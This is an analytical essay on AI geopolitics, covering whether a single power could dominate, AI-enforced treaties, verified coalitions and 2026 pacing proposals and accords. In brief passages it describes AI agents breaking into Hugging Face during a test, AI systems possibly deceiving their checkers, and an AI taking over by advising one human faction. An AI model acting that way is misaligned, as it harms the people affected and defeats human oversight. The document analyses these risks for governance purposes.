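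The phrase "seven months behind" is also easy to misread. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap, how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now, from a forward-looking gap, how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's current position. Published figures are usually backward-looking, but the forward-looking gap matters more for a decisive lead, and it could be longer if the laggard has less compute.

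ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that leading American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. The institute calculates that this should put the American labs about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. It thinks Chinese labs make up about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk expects followers to gain somewhat more than this, since they can also buy last year's training data cheaply, steal secrets and pick up ideas that others have shown to work.

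Diffusion of this kind is probably the most important check on a decisive lead. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation works even if the leader guards its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because the follower needs only the model's answers. Other labs in the follower's country can then distil from the copy. According to Epoch AI, models whose weights anyone can download have been only about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

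But diffusion takes time, and it may not be enough for followers to keep up. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a lab that understood a rival's innovations on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. A project in the middle of an intelligence explosion could also stop releasing models and use them only for its own research, which would leave its rivals with nothing new to distil. Spies and departing employees could still carry ideas out, but followers would lose one of their main ways of keeping up when they most needed it.

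A singleton run by a company looks much less likely than one run by a state. With a lead of weeks, a company would need its explosion to be nearly over before the next company's began. It would also have to deal with its own government, which starts with far more hard power. Forethought expects that government to monitor the company and, if necessary, take control of it by force or threaten to.

A government project would start with the longer national lead and would have no higher authority that could intervene. Other countries could still threaten to go to war, or to withhold parts needed for making chips, unless the leader shared its model's weights. Such threats would be less effective against a coalition that had more military power and contained the entire chip supply chain. A seven-month lead isn't decisive at today's pace, but it might become decisive if AI systems greatly accelerated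 research, and nobody knows whether they will.

### Turning a lead into power

An enormous research advantage isn't the same as control of the world, but it might lead to it. Forethought suggests, while admitting that this is speculative, that a superintelligence might let its owners automate over 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm every other military without bloodshed, or prevent rival projects by sabotage or persuasion.

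*The Epoch Brief* summarises an argument by JS Denain and Anson Ho that such predictions often rest only on how capable AI will become, without seriously analysing how hard the technology would be to build. Locating every submarine in an ocean may be difficult for reasons that more intelligence doesn't remove. Physical industry also matters. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but dismisses this as an advantage in developing frontier models because chips are the scarce input and most of the power goes to industry. An industrial base of that size could still help considerably in a contest to build robots and weapons.

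Since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, people have argued about how much power a project would need to form a singleton. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, one participant argued that a project would only need to control a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies, rather than outproduce all of it, and that it could also steal what others produced. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that even at 10,000 times it would have only a modest fraction of world output. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a very successful AI firm's assets than the firm was to start seizing theirs. He made an exception for a sudden change in which resources are valuable, which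 might take a company from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%. Leading developers are much larger now, so they would need a smaller increase in productivity to reach the same scale.

Another participant gave the Spanish conquests in America as an example of a decisive advantage. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. Disease and many local allies who wanted to be rid of their rulers also helped them, so their lead in technology only partly explains their success. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, thought the allies strengthened the comparison, because an AI system could also take over by advising one human faction in a war against the others.

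A lead in AI already gives some practical advantage in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. The company let partners use it to find and fix bugs before the public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. A developer with other aims could have kept such a tool for attack. But Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best freely downloadable model is only six to seven months behind on these skills, so such an advantage doesn't last long by itself.

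The holder of a decisive lead might also decline to use it. The usual precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, but Grace's readers disagreed about whether that lead was decisive. One thought that the few bombs available in the first year, used without moral restraint, could have given the United States control of the world. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. A government that saw a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction would probably leave things as they were. An AI system with very ambitious goals and no aversion to risk might take the gamble.

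Even a government in the lead with no wish to rule could feel pressure to stop others from catching up, because on current figures the next project might reach the same position several months later. Bostrom expects the holder of a decisive lead to be able to stop them, especially in technologies essential to its own security. An agency that permanently prevented every rival from developing superintelligence would already have much of a singleton's power.

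### A deal that AI systems enforce

Rivals might also form a singleton because none was confident of winning. As in Fearon's account of war, they should prefer some division of the gains to a destructive fight, if they could trust each other to keep to the agreement.

Suppose country A would have an 80% chance of conquering country B in a war that would badly damage both. They could avoid the war by spinning a wheel with the same odds. But if A lost the spin, it could attack anyway, so B would have to win both the spin and the war to survive. Its chance of survival would be 4% (20% of 20%) instead of the 20% it would have if it refused to spin, so it would refuse. Buying B off fails for a similar reason, since A could take back the payment after B surrendered.

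On one view, AI could be the enforcer that rivals now lack. They would hand their weapons to an AI system that followed an agreed set of rules and attacked anyone who broke them. In return, each would receive a guaranteed share of wealth or influence, perhaps based on its chance of winning a conflict. A declining power would no longer need to strike a rising one while it still could, so states could escape the Thucydides trap, named after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on fear of Athens' growing power. The rivals' AI systems would work out the details among themselves, and leaders would accept the terms because they already relied on those systems to run their armies and economies.

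States have occasionally created an enforcer above themselves. The American states gave control of hard power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union have given up some of their sovereignty. Such transfers can be incomplete. In 1861, eleven American states still had enough power to fight a four-year war over leaving the union.

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) gives a reason to expect AIs to do better. It compares two AIs with two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and act without full information about each other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on others, because managers and employees have aims of their own. Two AIs might merge much more easily by creating a third AI to serve both their goals.

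In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai describes how AIs might merge by combining their utility functions, meaning the numerical scores that represent how much each values every outcome. A simple version gives the new AI the goal of maximising

*wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂,

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the original functions and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the first AI has negotiated for its own. The new AI has no reason to betray either side, because serving both is what it wants. AIs that could do this wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai takes this as a reason to doubt Robin Hanson's hope that people could rely on laws they shared with far more capable machines.

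To merge, the two sides would still have to bargain over *w*, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Today's AI systems also don't have explicit utility functions that anyone could add together. AI systems' ability to coordinate may improve gradually, in which case one side might gain a decisive lead before they can merge.

AIs that act for governments face a deeper difficulty. Dai points out that if people can shut an AI down or change how it works, it may be unable to merge with an AI that isn't under the same control. A government will want this power over its own AI. But if the government can overrule the AI at any time, the AI's promises are no more credible than the government's. To make a binding commitment, the government would have to give up control before it knew how well the arrangement would work.

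### What would make a machine enforcer credible

The parties would first need to know which rules the enforcer would follow. Reading its weights doesn't reveal how it will behave, and one party might secretly sabotage the training of a jointly built system. Each tool for checking the system would itself need checking. Very capable AIs might find better ways to check such systems than people have, but they might also become better at deception, and detection might not improve faster than deception.

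A state can accept a deal without being certain that its enforcer will stay uncorrupted. In the earlier example of two states that dispute $100, fighting was worth $30 to each, and an equal split gives each $50. If a corrupted enforcer would leave a side with nothing, that side should accept the deal as long as it thinks the chance of corruption is below 40%. If corruption would cost it another $50, perhaps because the enforcer would use the side's former weapons against it, the limit falls to 20%. A state that expected permanent subjection would count the loss as far greater and demand much stronger guarantees.

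The enforcer would also need enough power that the parties couldn't defeat it, or it couldn't hold them to the agreement. They might therefore transfer their weapons to it in small, matched steps, at sites they could all monitor, so that none was ever much weaker than the others. At some point, though, the enforcer would become stronger than all of them, and after that they couldn't correct a mistake. Higher stakes would make a settlement more valuable but would also increase the reward for striking before the transfer was complete, so they wouldn't necessarily encourage agreement.

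The case for a permanent authority is that, if everyone accepts a deal, they should prefer to settle the matter for good rather than risk another contest later. Small agreements would then grow into larger ones. The arrangement would also be hard to end. If the enforcer had to return everyone's weapons in 20 years, each side would spend the last few years preparing for that day, and the commitment problem would recur.

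This reasoning assumes that the parties know what they will want in the distant future. A government unsure of that could reasonably value the right to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) finds that existing arms control and environmental treaties mainly regulate how a state may withdraw, and suggests that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. An AI enforcer could also have a narrow task, such as keeping training runs below a limit, while states kept their armies. It would have much less power than a singleton, and the states could later abolish it. The pressure towards a permanent arrangement is strongest if the rivals give up all their hard power, which they don't have to do to slow an AI race.

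### Convergence of values

A singleton could also form without a winner or a treaty, if all sufficiently advanced societies came to hold the same values. There is some reason to expect this if moral truths exist and greater intelligence helps people and machines discover them.

AI might also bring people's values closer together simply because people everywhere rely on models with similar assumptions. Qian points out that American and Chinese labs do the first stage of training largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. But developers shape a model's behaviour more deliberately in later training, which is a growing share of the total. Qian cites an estimate that this later training took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. That would give governments plenty of opportunity to have their models trained to hold different values.

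Some kinds of convergence would also leave states as rivals. Two leaders who each believe that their own nation should come first share a principle, but it sets them against each other. Even if both wanted only what was best for humanity, each leader might think they were the better judge of how to achieve it. Two states with identical aims could still race if neither knew the other shared them. Convergence is therefore the least likely of these routes in the near future, though its likelihood over many thousands of years is hard to judge.

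### Why several powers might remain

Rivals can stop a leader without catching up with it, by attacking its data centres or corrupting its training runs, and the prospect of a world government would give them more reason to try. Forethought expects countries outside the first AGI project to be more likely to steal its model weights, take shortcuts on safety or launch military strikes if they think the project could end up ruling them. Forethought therefore wants the project to offer them major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Sabotage works only if rivals notice the danger in time, and a leader with better AI could also sabotage them.

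Nuclear weapons are a stronger obstacle to a singleton. Suppose a state can launch 200 warheads and its rival has a defence that stops each one with 99% probability. If the failures are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets through. An attacker might destroy most of the 200 before launch, but it would have to be extremely confident of finding them. As long as a few states keep weapons that nobody can reliably neutralise, no one can simply impose taxes or borders on those states. But deterrence wouldn't stop the leader in AI from becoming vastly richer, and a nuclear state that depended on the leader's technology might eventually give up its weapons in exchange for access.

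The weaker powers could also combine against the strongest, which is one of the objections that AI Impacts' essay addresses. The second to tenth most powerful states could usually defeat the most powerful one together, but they rarely try, because they distrust one another and each would like the others to bear the burden. Two or three large blocs seem more plausible than a single alliance of all the others against the leader.

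A balance between blocs could last. The Cold War did not end in conquest, and each bloc, like a world government, could use the methods that might let an AI-run institution preserve itself for centuries. If every bloc could prevent revolt at home and deter attack from abroad, nothing would force them to merge. The danger would come earlier, when AI might be changing the balance of power faster than governments could respond.

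## What a verified coalition is, and how existing agreements compare

If several powers remain after advanced AI arrives, none of them can simply impose limits on the others, so any limits have to come from agreement. A verified coalition is one form that such an agreement could take. Writers on AI governance have no settled name or test for it, so the definition below is a working one, made for this comparison. An arrangement between states, firms or both is a verified coalition if it meets four conditions:

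1. The members together hold so many of the key inputs to AI, such as chips and skilled researchers, that outsiders could not overtake them while they held back.
2. The members state their limits in terms that somebody can check.
3. Each member can verify that its rivals are complying.
4. The members have a response ready that they could carry out before a breach became decisive.

The first condition matters because members slow down and outsiders don't. Suppose the members hold a share *s* of the world's AI compute and the outsiders pool the rest. The members can then cut their own use to

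(1 − *s*)/*s*

of what they have before the outsiders match them. With 90% of the compute, they could cut their use to a ninth. With two thirds they could only halve it, and with half they couldn't slow down at all. If leading American labs really have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, they could slow down a great deal by themselves. But this is too generous, because followers copy from leaders and will also get more chips. A coalition meant to last for years would probably have to include China.

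A promise to develop AI responsibly fails the second condition, because two honest people could disagree about whether a company had kept it. A promise to use no more than 100,000 chips of a certain type in one training run would meet it, because an inspector could count the chips.

The third condition is about rivals in particular. Even if a company's auditor is honest, a competitor that never learns what the auditor found still has to guess.

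The fourth condition depends on the response window, which is the time the other parties have to act on a breakout before it becomes decisive. They might restart their own programmes, cut off the cheat's chip supply or, at the extreme, attack its data centres. A plan that takes a year won't work if the window is three months.

### Alliances, standards and threats of sabotage

States in an alliance combine against somebody outside it. NATO's members promise to defend one another, which doesn't require them to cap their own forces. A group of democracies that pooled their chips to stay ahead of China would also be an alliance. They could turn it into a verified coalition by limiting their own AI development and checking on one another, but the rival whose cheating they feared most would still be outside it.

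A voluntary standard can set very precise requirements, but a company can drop it when following it hurts the business. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that competition can still spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical review by thezvi, objects that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race to superintelligence. Both effects are plausible, but competition probably works best at spreading practices that demand little of a company, and a company that slows down can lose its lead.

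Deterrence by sabotage doesn't require an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival might start with spying and then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position.

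MAIM is attractive because no state has to trust another's promises. In the race game, a lone racer would give up if it had at least a one-in-three chance of its payoff falling from 4 to 1. A saboteur can cause that fall only if it finds the project and stops it. If its spies have a 60% chance of finding the project and its attack has a 50% chance of working, the combined chance is 30%, which is slightly too low to deter the racer. Even a successful attack might delay the project by only a few months, or start a war.

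It is also unclear what would provoke an attack. Each state would decide for itself which of its rival's projects were too threatening, and the rival might think an ordinary training run was no other state's concern. States that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide or bury their data centres, which would leave every state knowing less about the others' projects.

On its own, MAIM has a response but no agreed limit, and it relies on spies for verification. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states make clear which actions would bring which response, build data centres away from cities and consider AI-assisted inspections. These proposals would bring MAIM considerably closer to a verified coalition, because clear limits help with the second condition and inspections with the third. Sabotage would then be one of several possible responses to a breach.

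### When a coalition becomes a singleton

A coalition becomes a singleton when its members can no longer leave and none of them could resist enforcement. A treaty that forbids members to leave doesn't create a singleton if they still have their own armies and chip factories, because they can leave despite the treaty.

The reverse case is harder. Suppose a treaty lets any member leave at a few months' notice, but a central agency can remotely switch off every advanced chip in the world. A member that left would lose its AI systems the same day, so its right to leave would be worth very little. An agency that controlled only chips would lack a singleton's power over taxes and borders. But if armies and economies came to depend on AI, the agency could probably gain that power by threatening to switch off the chips.

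This is in tension with the fourth condition, because harsher and more certain punishment deters cheating better but also brings the coalition closer to a singleton. Members could limit the problem by responding separately, for example by each resuming its own research or refusing to sell chips to the cheater. No member would then have to hand its power to a central agency, though some might leave the burden of punishment to others.

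### How agreements between governments score

The table applies the four conditions to two older treaties and to the main arrangements that governments made in 2026.

| | Members hold the key inputs? | Checkable limits? | Can rivals verify? | Response ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START treaty, 2011–2026 | Mostly | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol, since 1989 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, but slow |
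| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Mostly | No limits | No | No |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Partly | Barely | No | No |
| White House accord | For a while | No | No | No |

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. The two countries owned close to 90% of the world's nuclear warheads, so no outsider could overtake them quickly. They exchanged data, and each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Each kept enough weapons to retaliate, and spare warheads it could load onto existing missiles if the other cheated. Either could withdraw at three months' notice, so they were never close to forming a singleton.

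Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. By January 2025 the US State Department could no longer confirm that Russia was under the warhead limit. This was worrying but not an emergency, because a few dozen extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two arsenals of that size. A state that secretly exceeded a limit on AI training might gain much more. The treaty expired in February 2026. By then China was building up its arsenal, so the first condition was getting weaker too. Trump argued for arms control negotiations between the United States, Russia and China, according to the American list of results from the September summit, included in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (Tulsa Today, 2026).

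The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It took effect only after countries with at least two thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals had joined, and members agreed to restrict trade in them with countries that stayed out. Eventually every UN member joined. Diplomats wrote the limits as percentages of each country's past production and consumption. Compliance is harder to check than the limits are to state, because governments report their own figures.

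Atmospheric measurements provided a second check. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical whose production should have ended worldwide by 2010, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action and emissions fell. So the members found and corrected a serious breach, but this took more than five years. A rival in an AI race probably couldn't tolerate the delay that the ozone layer could. Illegal training runs also don't release a gas that other countries can measure from a distance.

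Neither treaty therefore proves that a verified coalition for AI would work, but they show that rivals, or nearly every state in the world, can sometimes agree on numerical limits and keep to them for years.

### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk about AI, but they have agreed to almost no limits on it. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments. The US government had issued no similar statement when the Washington think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

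By September the Americans were willing to announce one too. When Xi visited Washington, the two countries set up what the US government calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

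The channel could still prevent a disaster. During a test in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If American agents did the same to a Chinese hospital, Chinese leaders would have to judge whether it was an accident or an attack, and a quick explanation from Washington might help. But a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. The channel doesn't solve Fearon's information problem, because it doesn't make either side's claims more believable.

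Even if both governments report honestly, they have much to do before the channel is useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and probably hire technical staff to handle the reports. He said a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's version would produce many more notifications and reveal much more about each side's systems.

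Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. This resembles the models in which the leader is willing to pause and the laggard isn't, though it's doubtful that the United States is willing either, since Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share America's lead.

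Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Biden in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

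This is the closest the two countries have come in 2026 to a limit on AI, but as Bessent describes it, it is very hard to check. A weapons system that waits for an officer's approval looks much the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a military could switch from one to the other by changing the software. Even an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour is arguably involved in each decision. The agreement also covers only military uses of AI, so it would not slow a race to build better systems.

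Both governments may still keep it, because neither has much reason to want a machine to start a war. The situation could be close to a pure assurance game. Slowing AI development is different, and Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. He described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

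As of early December, Trump and Xi expect to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami mid-month. The business left for that meeting seems to be mainly tariffs.

### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, particularly for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to stop the models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess them, and a committee of the company's board will oversee all of this work.

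These are sensible promises, and they come from most of the leading American developers and the main designer of AI chips. Together, the signatories have enough compute to stay ahead of outsiders for some time. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. No Chinese company signed the accord.

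The accord does badly on the other conditions because it doesn't limit how capable a model may be, how much compute a company may use or how fast it may go. A company could therefore comply fully and still race as hard as it liked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. Neither has promised to show the other its results.

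The accord also has no penalty for violations and is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. If Congress did that and also chose a common auditor, companies would know much more about what their competitors were doing. Congress would still need to add a limit for the auditor to check.

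### What AI companies have offered

Company leaders have proposed more than governments have agreed to. In the July 2026 appeal *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked for tools that would help with the third condition, but asking for tools doesn't commit anyone to slow down.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him, and he thought that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

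He proposed three steps, not necessarily in order. Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would see how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, so they could notice a secret acceleration that an annual audit would miss. To reassure a rival, though, they would have to tell the rival, or somebody it trusts, what they found without revealing how the models work.

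The second step would add the missing limits. Amodei admits that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rival companies to hold back their products. Without it, each company can only slow down alone, which the race discourages.

In his second essay, on 30 November, he asks for a law instead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the five principles. Frontier companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. All frontier companies would have to accept embedded evaluators.

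The fourth principle is a speed limit. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Under the fifth principle, regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he gives no values for the levels.

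For American companies, this would nearly meet the conditions. The waiting period is a clear limit, evaluators inside each company could check whether it was waiting, and a regulator could act against a company that wasn't. Unlike rival states, the companies also have a government above them that can enforce the rules. The capability levels would be much harder to check until somebody defined them.

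The law wouldn't bind China. If the 90-day wait delayed every new generation of American models but no Chinese ones, the average American lead of about seven months would be gone by the third generation. This is a worst case, because human researchers could keep working during the wait, and Chinese labs that copy American models would have to wait for them too. But this risk explains why Amodei wants to combine the law with controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres. Those controls would protect the first condition for a time, but might make China less willing to join.

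Anthropic's own measures are weaker than the ones Amodei wants for everyone. It has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has also adopted a 14-day waiting period, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). A company with the typical lead of about seven weeks could lose all of it by waiting 60 days alone, but would lose less than a third by waiting 14. The gap between what Anthropic does and what it recommends is therefore roughly what one would expect from a company that would slow down further if others did, but also from one that wanted credit for caution without giving up much. Amodei calls the measures experiments and not permanent commitments, so competitors can't rely on them in either case.

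Critics quoted by Common Dreams (2026) suspect the second explanation or think the plan is too weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes many of the proposals but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, which would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do. If they are right, rules that match safeguards to capability levels would create a false sense of security, and limiting inputs such as compute would be safer because it doesn't require predicting a model's behaviour.

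Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. An inspector could check a pause fairly easily, since any large training run would break it. Checking the ban would first require an agreed test for whether a system surpasses human intellectual abilities.

OpenAI published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. A News reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a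 model's behaviour.

To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

and a lower number is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. The appeal of the measure is that it is a single number and tends to improve steadily as models get better.

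Perplexity is not yet a checkable limit, though. Suppose two models each give the word "unbelievable" a one-in-eight chance. One treats it as a single piece and scores 8. The other splits it into three pieces, gives each a one-in-two chance and scores 2. They predicted the word equally well. Developers could solve this by measuring per character and agreeing on a secret set of texts, but they would then need to let somebody else run the test. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot verify. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between labs and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable through such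 reasoning.

InfoCom adds that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. The proposal therefore outlines the second condition but includes little of the third or fourth. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They ask other developers to make the same commitment, which would be significant if others could tell when a company was about to break it.

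In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. It now cites the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common rules. Anthropic delayed its own training two months later, and says that no safety incident prompted the decision. Neither company had made its restraint conditional on the other's.

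## What proposed agreements would limit, and for how long

An agreement would make each side's restraint depend on the other's, unlike the separate pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Several groups have proposed terms. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would halt AI progress, potentially for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, in which the United States and China slow down, pause and then build superintelligence in 2040. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year pause that would depend on the design of AI chips, and two of them explained it to the magazine Nautilus. Countries could also build the most advanced AI together, as they once did with communications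 satellites.

| | What it limits | Who must join | Who decides | How it ends | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher draft | Training runs, chip clusters and some research | US and China, then nearly everyone | US and China, each with a veto | When both agree it is safe | Supervised use of AI chips |
| Plan A | The speed of AI progress, then its level | US and China, then others with major AI programmes or chip suppliers | Each government, for its own companies | Restart in 2040, or later if necessary | Shared research and fast growth |
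| Inference-only chips | The ability to train new models | US and China, preferably others | Governments that control chip supply | After about ten years | Continued use of existing models |
| Joint project | Competing projects | Countries with the technology and money | Members, by agreed shares | New terms after a fixed period | A vote and a share of the results |

### Halting before superintelligence

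Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and anyone could do a smaller run without permission. The draft would cap further training of existing models at 10²³ operations. Governments couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded, but they could try to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

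Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, the upper limit. Hobbyists would therefore be unlikely to break the rules by accident, and anyone cheating with one small hidden cluster would make slow progress. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the upper limit in under three hours. OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, according to William Fithian, a statistician who co-wrote the chip proposal. The draft would therefore limit legal training runs to about a thousandth of the computation used in a current frontier run, or less.

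A limit on computation wouldn't be enough by itself, because better methods have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After five more years at that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. One invention, the transformer architecture behind current language models, equaled about two years of such progress. So the draft would also restrict research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training over many small sites. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

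An Executive Council would run the agreement by consensus, with the United States and China as its first members. In an emergency, a technical body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Any country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would then have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If the remaining members had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, they could bomb its data centres as a last resort.

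This would be a coalition for the two Council members, but a small country might see it as joint rule by two great powers. Small countries could recommend amendments but not vote on them, and could leave only by giving up most of their AI.

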